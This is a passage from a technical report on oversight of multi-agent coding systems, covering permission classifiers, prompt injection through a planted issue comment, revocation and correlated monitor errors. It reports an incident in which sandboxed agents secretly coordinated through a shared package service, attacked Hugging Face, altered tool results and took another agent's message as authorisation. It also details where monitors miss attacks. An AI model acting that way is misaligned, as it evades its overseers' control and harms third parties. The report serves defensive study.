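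Neither check is well suited to catching false claims, so auto mode covers the spread of authority better than the spread of false beliefs. If the researcher only reads pages and then recommends package B, its list of actions contains nothing suspicious. At the next delegation, replacing a package looks like an ordinary way to fix a bug, and the classifier's input does not include the comment that suggested it. The return check does not remove unsupported claims from the text, unlike the Observer that Safin and colleagues added to their four-agent system.

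The return warning also goes to the orchestrator, which is another model, so a developer who wants to see it should make sure it reaches the log.

### What the tests found

Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
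| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work, but also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

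In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. This weakness matters for delegation because a subagent's task looks like consent. Anthropic does not give separate error rates for the checks made when a task is delegated and when the subagent returns its results.

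The 0.4% also adds up over a long job. If errors were independent, a job with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. This is why a block returns the agent to its work instead of ending the session.

#### Later figures from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often the auto mode classifier and people block dangerous commands. Anthropic's research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in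 a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them. The 13.6% figure is a weaker guide to how developers behave, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, and Anthropic's earlier test suggests that the classifier performs worse on commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

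Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

Outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, whose overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the known examples.

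Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode adds. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode.

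Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a counterexample, an attack by Johann Rehberger that was not among the 72 scenarios. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the version.

#### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for infrastructure work. Each request made the user's aim clear but left unclear exactly what the agent could change and how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because it does not review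 edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard tasks. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. The result still shows where auto mode is weakest, and an orchestrator's one-line task message can easily be as vague as these requests.

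*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test involving commands whose danger lies outside their text. For example, a standard command for clearing out old build files may also delete the source code, depending on the project's build instructions. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell whether it will.

Of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference of nine tasks. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product.

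Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the agent's environment, with no network access. It then gives the approving model a short report of what the command changed, read or tried to contact. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 6.7% and 7.8% on the two benchmarks. With the report, the approving model also blocked only 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 61.8% for the same model without it.

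Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command, on top of the roughly three seconds the model takes to decide. It suits the coder, whose work can stay in a sandbox, but not the releaser, because nobody can rehearse a real deployment without a network. Wu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### Whether a classifier can replace a person

The case for the classifier rests on how people use permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of them, and later 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness. But many users avoid the prompts altogether, and without a classifier their agents' actions would go unreviewed. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 43% of active command-line users had rules that in practice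 let the agent run almost anything.

Prompts also limit how long an agent can work alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One developer cannot read every command from thirty subagents anyway.

The argument against relying on a classifier instead of a person is that a careful person knows things the classifier does not, such as which server matters this week or whether a colleague still needs a branch. Anthropic accepts this. It describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier's mistakes are also easier to exploit than a person's, because an attacker can try many versions of an attack against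 the same model and then use the one that works against everyone who relies on it.

Some of the companies Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but he reads every code review Claude writes for a colleague before it goes out. Garner Health's platform manager does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

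Anthropic's figures support this division, since users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Prompts and plans are not equally likely to deserve rejection, but people do seem to pay attention when a decision is infrequent and large enough to have an opinion about. In the bug fix, the classifier could reasonably decide whether the coder may run a test, while the developer decides whether to approve the new package and the release. A policy check should enforce those two approvals so that a classifier's mistake cannot bypass them.

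### What monitoring one agent at a time can miss

Auto mode tracks a handoff because the harness carries it out. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that agents can also influence each other through channels that no harness treats as a handoff.

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service for software packages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety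 group.

OpenAI's overseers saw parts of this early. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What overseers could see | What they missed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
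| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | The leaders of the response did not recognise the message board or its importance |
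| 8–13 July | The service held the agents' messages, and OpenAI held transcripts of their reasoning | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials led to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | |

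Much of the evidence therefore existed, but it was in different places and nobody put it together in time. OpenAI had not given these agents its tool for working together, so a log of official handoffs would have shown a great many unconnected agents. But one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

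An individual transcript can also be misleading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and such a run may look like an ordinary failure. Another agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a different agent told it to, treating that message as authorisation. A log that recorded who gave each approval would have shown that no person had approved the action.

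Monitoring each agent separately would still have helped. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, its Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. These claims come from the company responsible, which improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. They are plausible, however, because the agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning.

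It is less clear whether the agents managed to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may not count alterations this small. All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The safest response is to keep a second record outside the agent's environment, such as the network's or the code host's log, and compare it with the transcript.

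The volume of records was also a problem. The investigators spent about $400,000 on model usage over six days, mostly to have AI agents read the transcripts, and those agents made errors that took time to discover. A complete log is of little use during an incident unless software can find the few entries that matter. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

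A company's coding agents are unlikely to behave this way often. Many of the agents in the incident had tasks that were probably impossible, and some could keep trying for days. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production harness and instructions. But most companies have a package cache, an issue tracker or a shared drive that several agents can write to. The log should record each write to such a place as a possible message and each later read as its delivery.

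### Which signals need an alert, and who receives it

Each alert has to go to a person outside the delegation chain, because the orchestrator may have already accepted the hostile text. The table lists suggested signals for the bug fix and for similar jobs.

| Signal | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| A subagent's task adds a new package, destination or release that the developer did not request, and the log shows no trusted source for it | The developer who started the job |
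| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or an agent seeks the same result another way after a block | The developer, or the agent's named owner if the job is unattended |
| The return check adds a warning to a subagent's report | The developer, before the orchestrator delegates again |
| An agent acts with no recorded parent, or after its parent's job has ended | The security team and the owner of the credential it used |
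| A credential appears outside its task, or an agent creates an account or raises its own privileges | The on-call security engineer, at any hour |
| Agents with unrelated tasks read and write in the same place, or traffic to a shared service rises sharply | The service's owner and the on-call security engineer, together |
| An agent's log stops, its settings change, or its transcript disagrees with an outside record | The on-call security engineer, not only the agent's owner |

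Ordinary code can detect most of these signals by comparing fields in the log. Code alone isn't enough to judge whether a requirement goes beyond the request or whether two actions are meant to achieve the same result. A model can help with those judgments, provided that a mistake would only waste a person's time.

A single blocked action should not page anyone. If an organisation's agents take 50,000 harmless actions a day, about 200 of them would be wrongly blocked at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, and staff would soon dismiss the alerts as quickly as they accept permission prompts. A weekly review of the blocks is enough to find rules that need changing.

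The person who receives a serious alert must be able to pause the work without first proving that something is wrong. Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a rule that it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Responders also need to see earlier alerts about the same agents or service. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June knew about the message board, but the people leading the next response eight days later did not.

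## Stopping a chain when one agent is compromised

Ending the agent named in a serious alert may not be enough to stop the chain. Ending the researcher would stop it from reading any more of the stranger's issue, but by then the orchestrator may have accepted its report, the coder may be working from it, and anything the researcher started or saved may remain.

### What remains after one agent ends

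After someone stops an agent, the agents it started can keep running. Reid and colleagues call these orphaned instances. Their credentials still work, and the person who stopped the parent agent may not know they exist.

Even the agent itself may keep running after the harness reports that it has stopped. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that Claude Code's tool for stopping a task reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) interrupted a 30-second command in another harness, which immediately reported the command as aborted, but it ran to the end in all three attempts. Background sessions in Claude Code also continue after the terminal is closed, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*.

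In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), Sajjad Khan tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. Five of the six can pause for approval before an action, and in all five, a parallel action could take effect during the pause. The tests used minimal programs without a language model, so they show that these failures are possible but not how often they occur.

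A compromised agent's output can also cause harm after the agent is stopped. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted faulty output in workflows of seven agents. Cancelling the agent that produced it prevented all further harm in only 12 of 42 runs. In the rest, the harm came from other agents that had already read the output. Cancelling their queued actions would have achieved little, because in a related count only one of 76 preventable harmful actions had been issued at the time of the alert.

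Files, settings and scheduled tasks can restart the problem later. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds that stopping an agent can trigger activity, for example if a program starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Zhan and colleagues recount that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, halting the experiments and wiping the shared package repository did not end contact between the agents, and within two days newly started agents had built another message board.

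### The Agent-ZTA model

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a way to restrict the affected part of a chain and leave the rest running. ZTA stands for zero trust architecture, an approach that judges each request on current information instead of trusting a program because it logged in earlier.

The model separates two sets of actions. *D* is the most an agent was ever granted through a particular delegation path, so it can contain only actions that every handoff on the path passed on. *E*(*t*) is what the agent may do at time *t*. The basic rule is

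*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

A policy check calculates *E*(*t*) as an intersection:

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *C*(*t*) ∩ *K*(*t*)

*K*(*t*) contains the actions the policy allows given the condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. *C*(*t*) contains the actions allowed on the affected branch of the workflow, which can be in one of three modes. Normal mode adds no limit, restricted mode allows a configured list of actions, and jail mode allows a very short list or nothing. Jail mode only denies permissions, so isolating the process still requires a sandbox.

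A warning about one agent can affect agents both above and below it in the delegation chain. Suppose A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write. If A's condition deteriorates, the policy can revoke C's right to write but keep its right to read, even though C's credential hasn't changed. If the warning concerns C, the policy reassesses B's work on that branch but not B's other tasks. If the record of a relevant agent's condition is missing or out of date, the check denies the action.

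### The researcher is flagged after the coder has started

Suppose the coder started at 10:10, and at 10:16 a scanner finds a planted instruction in the comment the researcher read. The orchestrator is also running a documentation writer for an unrelated request. The table shows one reasonable policy. It lists "delegate" as an action because the response has to block it.

| Agent and work | *D* | *E* at 10:15 | *E* at 10:17 |
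|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, bug fix | read | read | nothing |
| Orchestrator, bug fix | read, delegate | read, delegate | read |
| Coder, bug fix | read, edit, test | read, edit, test | read |
| Orchestrator, documentation | read, delegate | read, delegate | read, delegate |
| Documentation writer | read, edit | read, edit | read, edit |

When the coder next asks to run a test, the check confirms the coder's identity and delegation path, and that testing is within *D*. But the current warnings show that the bug fix is in restricted mode, so the check refuses the request. The releaser has no credential yet, and the credential service should not issue one. If the alert turns out to be false, the policy can restore the coder's permissions without replacing its credential.

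The coder's row depends on a policy the organisation has to set in advance. The orchestrator started both subagents, so the coder is neither above nor below the researcher. Under Khan and Syed's rule, a warning travels up and down a delegation path, so it reaches the coder only if the policy treats the whole bug fix as one branch or counts the orchestrator's condition as relevant to the coder. Zhan and colleagues avoid this gap by recording what each agent read separately from who started it. A team using Agent-ZTA would need the same record to decide which agents belong to the affected branch.

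Khan and Syed give rules and worked traces but no experiment. They assume that something else detects the compromise and that every protected action goes through a check. The model guarantees only that an agent never gets more than *D*. Whether a warning reduces what the agent may do depends on the policy.

### Interrupting a running agent

Agent-ZTA does not cancel an action already in progress. If the coder began a long test at 10:15, the test would continue even after the check started refusing new actions. The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues addresses this case by requiring a permission change during a task to interrupt the agents in a long delegation chain, rather than relying only on a check at the start of the task.

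According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, after an interruption no new tool should start, the agent's helpers should stop, and the harness should withdraw any open requests for approval. If those requests stayed open, a developer could return to an old prompt and approve an action for an agent that colleagues believe they have stopped.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator signal its subagents to stop when it stops. They also recommend limiting how long each agent can run and how many agents there can be, in case some continue anyway. The signal would fail if the orchestrator had crashed or was the compromised agent, so the harness should keep the list of subagents and send the signal.

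### Revoking authority down the chain

Cascading revocation withdraws an agent's authority and any authority that other agents derived from it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one method, which gives each child agent a credential that works only with regular proof that its parent is still live. If each proof lasts 60 seconds, a child loses its authority about a minute after its parent stops. A shorter proof lifetime reduces this delay but makes a brief network fault more likely to stop healthy agents.

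When two orchestrators share a subagent, revoking everything below the compromised one can also remove authority that the subagent validly holds from the other. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single delegation link, so that an agent keeps its authority if another valid path supports it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that the shared agent must explicitly switch to the other path's authority for any work it continues. Without that switch, it could use its authority from the other orchestrator to finish the compromised orchestrator's job.

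Revocation can also come too late to stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose a release is waiting in a queue that checked the token on arrival and will not check it again. The release will still happen even if the harness reports a successful cancellation, the process has exited and the token has been revoked.

Zhu and Wang's remedy has two steps. The system first retires the current version of the authority, so nobody can issue more authority under it. Every service that could carry out a protected action then installs a barrier against the old version. In their small test suite, an action already scheduled still took effect in two runs that used cancellation alone and in one that used only the first step. It was rejected in the two runs that used both steps.

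The system reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the result is indeterminate. It never treats a timeout as success. If another vendor's cloud agent cannot show that it has stopped, the responders should record the result as indeterminate and block the agent's access on their own side.

### Stopping too little and too much

Zhan and colleagues compared ways of stopping a workflow after an alert, including their own system, Airlock, which follows the record of which agent read what. A2A is a protocol for communication between agents. The table counts runs in which no protected action based on faulty output took effect after the alert. "Healthy work kept" is the median share of unaffected work that finished without being repeated.

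| Response | Runs without further harm | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, quarantine everything the output reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, block only the routes to protected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint also repeated 25 external actions, which for a coding agent could mean sending a message or publishing a package twice.

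The narrowest response looks best in the table, but it can leave a misled agent working. In one smart-home test, it blocked the agent's commands to a lamp, but the agent kept using the faulty data to answer users. For the bug fix, quarantine makes more sense, because a coder working from a hostile report is unlikely to produce anything worth keeping.

These results come from favourable conditions, in which the workers were scripted, the alerts correctly named the faulty output, and every message and action passed through the system. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. Lu warns that incomplete records also lead responders to interrupt unrelated tasks, because they cannot tell which work is affected.

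When the records are uncertain, it is usually better to pause too much work at first and then release whatever proves unaffected. Pausing a coding agent loses an hour, but an organisation cannot recall a secret that has left its network. The exception is work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as a half-finished database change. If a service has to keep running, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

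### The response, in order

1. **Freeze actions.** Block pushes, deployments, messages, outgoing connections and new subagents on the affected branch, and make shared storage read-only. Disable any task set to start when an agent goes silent.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Begin with the researcher's, then revoke the coder's and the orchestrator's for this job, and anything derived from them. Try each one afterwards, because Cline believed it had revoked a token that still worked.
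3. **Stop descendants.** Use the log and the agent inventory to find subagents, background sessions, child processes, queued work and scheduled jobs. Something other than the harness should confirm that they have ended.
4. **Quarantine results.** Put reports, summaries, memory entries and build outputs where no agent can read them. Keep copies and their history, since deleting them first would destroy the evidence.
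5. **Review commits and configuration.** Inspect every change since the researcher opened the issue, including instruction files, hooks, lists of MCP servers, package lists and pipelines.
6. **Restart from a known state.** Rebuild from a copy the agents could not write to, issue new credentials and run a harmless test job. Then restore reading, editing and releasing one at a time.

The first two steps come before stopping the processes because finding every process takes time, and any agent not yet found could otherwise keep acting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also starts by cutting off credentials and outgoing connections, which responders can do before they know where the compromise started. It recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration, in case the attack targets the backups.

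A person or a separate program should run these steps. *AIR* (2026) builds containment and recovery into the agent's own loop. This may suit ordinary mistakes, but it relies partly on the agent's reasoning, which an attacker may have influenced.

Restoring the agents does not undo what they did outside the system. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback is the least developed capability in such systems, and that undoing external effects is even rarer. If the releaser has already deployed package B, the team needs a corrected release and may have to warn its users. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that when a team claims to have recovered, it should state which affected items it repaired and tested, and which it could not reach.

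### Rehearsing with a harmless marker

A team can practise this response on a copy of its system with test credentials. The team puts a made-up reference number in a test issue and has the agents copy it into a report, a commit and a saved note. The coder also starts a background process and a scheduled job that each write the number to an outside log every ten seconds. An unrelated job runs at the same time with a different number.

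After the coder has started, the organiser declares the researcher compromised. The responders then follow the six steps without knowing what the coder left running. The organiser measures three things:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time of the last action by anything affected, minus the time of the alert | 70 seconds, although the harness reported success after 40 |
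| Descendants missed | Affected agents, processes and jobs that can still act when the responders declare the chain stopped | 1 of 5 |
| Unrelated work interrupted | Unrelated tasks paused or repeated, divided by all unrelated tasks running | 2 of 10, or 20% |

The time taken to stop the chain has to come from the outside log or the service that received the action, because Khan's tests show that a framework can report a stop too early. The organiser should also search for the number in the quarantined files and then in the restored system, where it should no longer appear. Someone should read the saved notes for paraphrases.

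The team should repeat the exercise with an alert that arrives before the orchestrator reads the report, and again with part of the log missing. In the second case, the correct answer may be that nobody can tell whether everything has stopped. The organiser should keep watching until every scheduled job has had a chance to run, because a job set for midnight could still start after an hour without activity.

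## Estimating the risk that remains

A rehearsal measures only how quickly a team can stop a chain of agents. How often the team will have to do so depends on how many dangerous actions the agents attempt and how many of those get past the checks. Few organisations know either number precisely, but a rough calculation can still show which controls are worth improving.

### How small error rates add up

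If a check misses each dangerous action with probability *p*, and the agents attempt *n* of them, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a check misses each attempt with probability *p*, it catches all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The formula assumes that misses are independent.

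Suppose ten agents take 200 checked actions each, and 0.5% of these are dangerous. This example uses the error rates Anthropic first published for auto mode, a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions and a 0.4% rate of false blocks.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts | 10 × 200 × 0.005 | 10 |
| Attempts that get through, on average | 10 × 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Chance that at least one gets through | 1 − 0.83<sup>10</sup> | 84% |
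| Harmless actions blocked | 1,990 × 0.004 | About 8 |

The 0.5% rate is invented for the example, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.05% there would be one dangerous attempt and a 17% chance of a miss. A team can estimate its own rate by sorting blocked actions into dangerous and harmless ones. In the example, the log would contain about 16 blocks, roughly half of them correct. Dividing the correct blocks by 0.83 gives the number of dangerous attempts, if the 17% miss rate applies to that team's work. Retries count as attempts too, so an agent that tries the same dangerous action three times has a 43% chance of getting it through at least once.

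The 17% comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, so between 0.9 and 3 of the ten attempts would get through on average, and the chance of at least one miss would be between 63% and 97%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the small sample. Miss rates also vary with the kind of action, as the same calculation shows for other tests of auto mode:

| Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate | Average misses in ten | Chance of at least one |
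|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 5.7% | 0.6 | 44% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | 7% | 0.7 | 52% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | 1.1 | 69% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 1.7 | 84% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 7.0 | Over 99.9% |

An auditor should use the row closest to the organisation's own work, not the most recent or most favourable one.

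The example also assumes that every dangerous action reaches the check. If a share *u* never does, and the check misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*

In the test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%) never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of those that did, so the overall miss rate was 81.0%. If one in ten dangerous actions in the example bypassed the check, the overall miss rate would rise from 17% to 25%, and the chance of at least one miss from 84% to 95%.

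### When the misses come together

Suppose all ten attempts come from one poisoned file. The agents share a model, so they tend to misread the file in the same way. They also share a monitor, so if it allows one of their actions, it will probably allow the others for the same reason.

In the extreme case, the monitor misses either all ten attempts or none. The average stays at 1.7, because a 17% chance of ten misses gives the same average as ten separate 17% chances, but the distribution changes completely:

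| Correlation between misses | Average | At least one | Five or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.7 | 84% | 1.7% | About 1 in 50 million |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 41% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 1 (all or none) | 1.7 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The middle row uses a beta-binomial distribution, in which the miss rate itself varies from one poisoned file to another.

The independence formula therefore overstates how often something goes wrong here and greatly understates how bad it can be. The difference matters when damage grows faster than the number of misses. A team that can clean up one compromised repository in a day may be overwhelmed by ten, especially if all ten agents published changes that depend on each other. If damage grew with the square of the number of misses, average damage would be about four times as high in the all-or-none case as under independence.

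Correlation also makes test results less certain than they look. Ji and colleagues accounted for this by grouping all the actions from each prompt when they calculated the 95% interval for their 81.0% figure (73.8% to 87.4%).

### A second monitor of the same kind

An obvious remedy is to have another model review every action and to block anything that either monitor rejects. If each monitor misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same action is

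*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The table applies this to the ten attempts. It treats them as independent of each other to show the effect of the second monitor alone.

| Arrangement | Both miss an action | Average misses in ten | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | (17%) | 1.7 | 84% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 2.9% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 10.8% | 1.1 | 68% |
| Two, correlation 0.95 | 16.3% | 1.6 | 83% |

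The two higher correlations come from measurements of language models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between copies of a single model, which were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A second copy of the same monitor may therefore catch almost nothing that the first misses.

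A second monitor tends to share errors with the first even when it comes from another company. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, similarly found across more than 350 models that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

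Adding still more monitors soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is now the average correlation between pairs of judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

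None of these studies tested monitors on agents' actions. Kohli's judges mostly decided whether one sentence followed from another, and several of those judges are now old. The table's correlations are therefore illustrative, and an organisation should measure the correlation between its own monitors by running both on the same dangerous actions and counting how many both miss.

A person and a classifier can be compared in the same way. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed (5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands), so using both reviewers would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. A careful reviewer would do better, but these figures give little support for counting a routine permission prompt as an independent second check.

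A second reviewer is more useful if it has different evidence, such as Caper's report of what a command did in a sandbox. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, Wu and colleagues found that showing the approving model the whole conversation instead of just the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% of tasks, but the model also blocked more of the harmless versions of the tasks. When the model saw just the command and the report, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no harmless versions. When they asked the model to predict the effects instead, it still blocked most of the harmless versions.

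### A policy check at the final action

Another model's review makes each attempt less likely to get through, while a fixed rule can block an attempt outright. Suppose eight of the ten attempts need an action that the policy check denies, such as pushing a commit that the developer has not approved. Only the other two then depend on the monitor. On average 0.34 attempts get through, and the chance of at least one falls from 84% to 31%. Adding a second monitor instead of the policy check, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two monitors, would let an average of 1.1 of the ten attempts through.

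The difference is even greater when the misses happen together. If the poisoned file misleads all ten agents and the monitor, at most two attempts succeed instead of ten, because the policy check does not read the file. In the four-agent experiment by Safin and colleagues, such a check stopped every unsafe action, even though the attack had bypassed the reviewer each time. However, the experiment had only 24 different unsafe tasks, so zero failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% on new tasks of the same kind.

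A policy check that lacks a rule for a dangerous action will let that action through every time, whereas a model may catch it sometimes and miss it at other times. An auditor should therefore check which dangerous actions the rules cover rather than estimate an average miss rate.

Built-in controls may cover only a small share of the security rules that developers write. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared these rules, as written in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's project instruction file, with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the rules, and labels from human annotators suggest that the true share is lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't check. An organisation can add a scanner for known kinds of secret, but it can't write a rule that recognises every bad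 fix or every false statement in a report. The risk estimate for those cases still depends on the judgement of models and people.

### Weighing likelihood against damage

So far, every miss has counted equally. In the bug fix, a mistake by the coder may only take time to fix by restoring a sandbox, while a mistake by the releaser can reach every customer. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Such a scale ranks harms but does not measure how much worse one is than another, so an organisation has to estimate that separately.

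As an invented example, suppose the coder makes nine of the ten dangerous attempts and the releaser makes one. A missed attempt takes one hour to repair if the coder made it and 200 hours if the releaser did.

| Agent | Attempts | Average misses | Cost of each miss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1.53 | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
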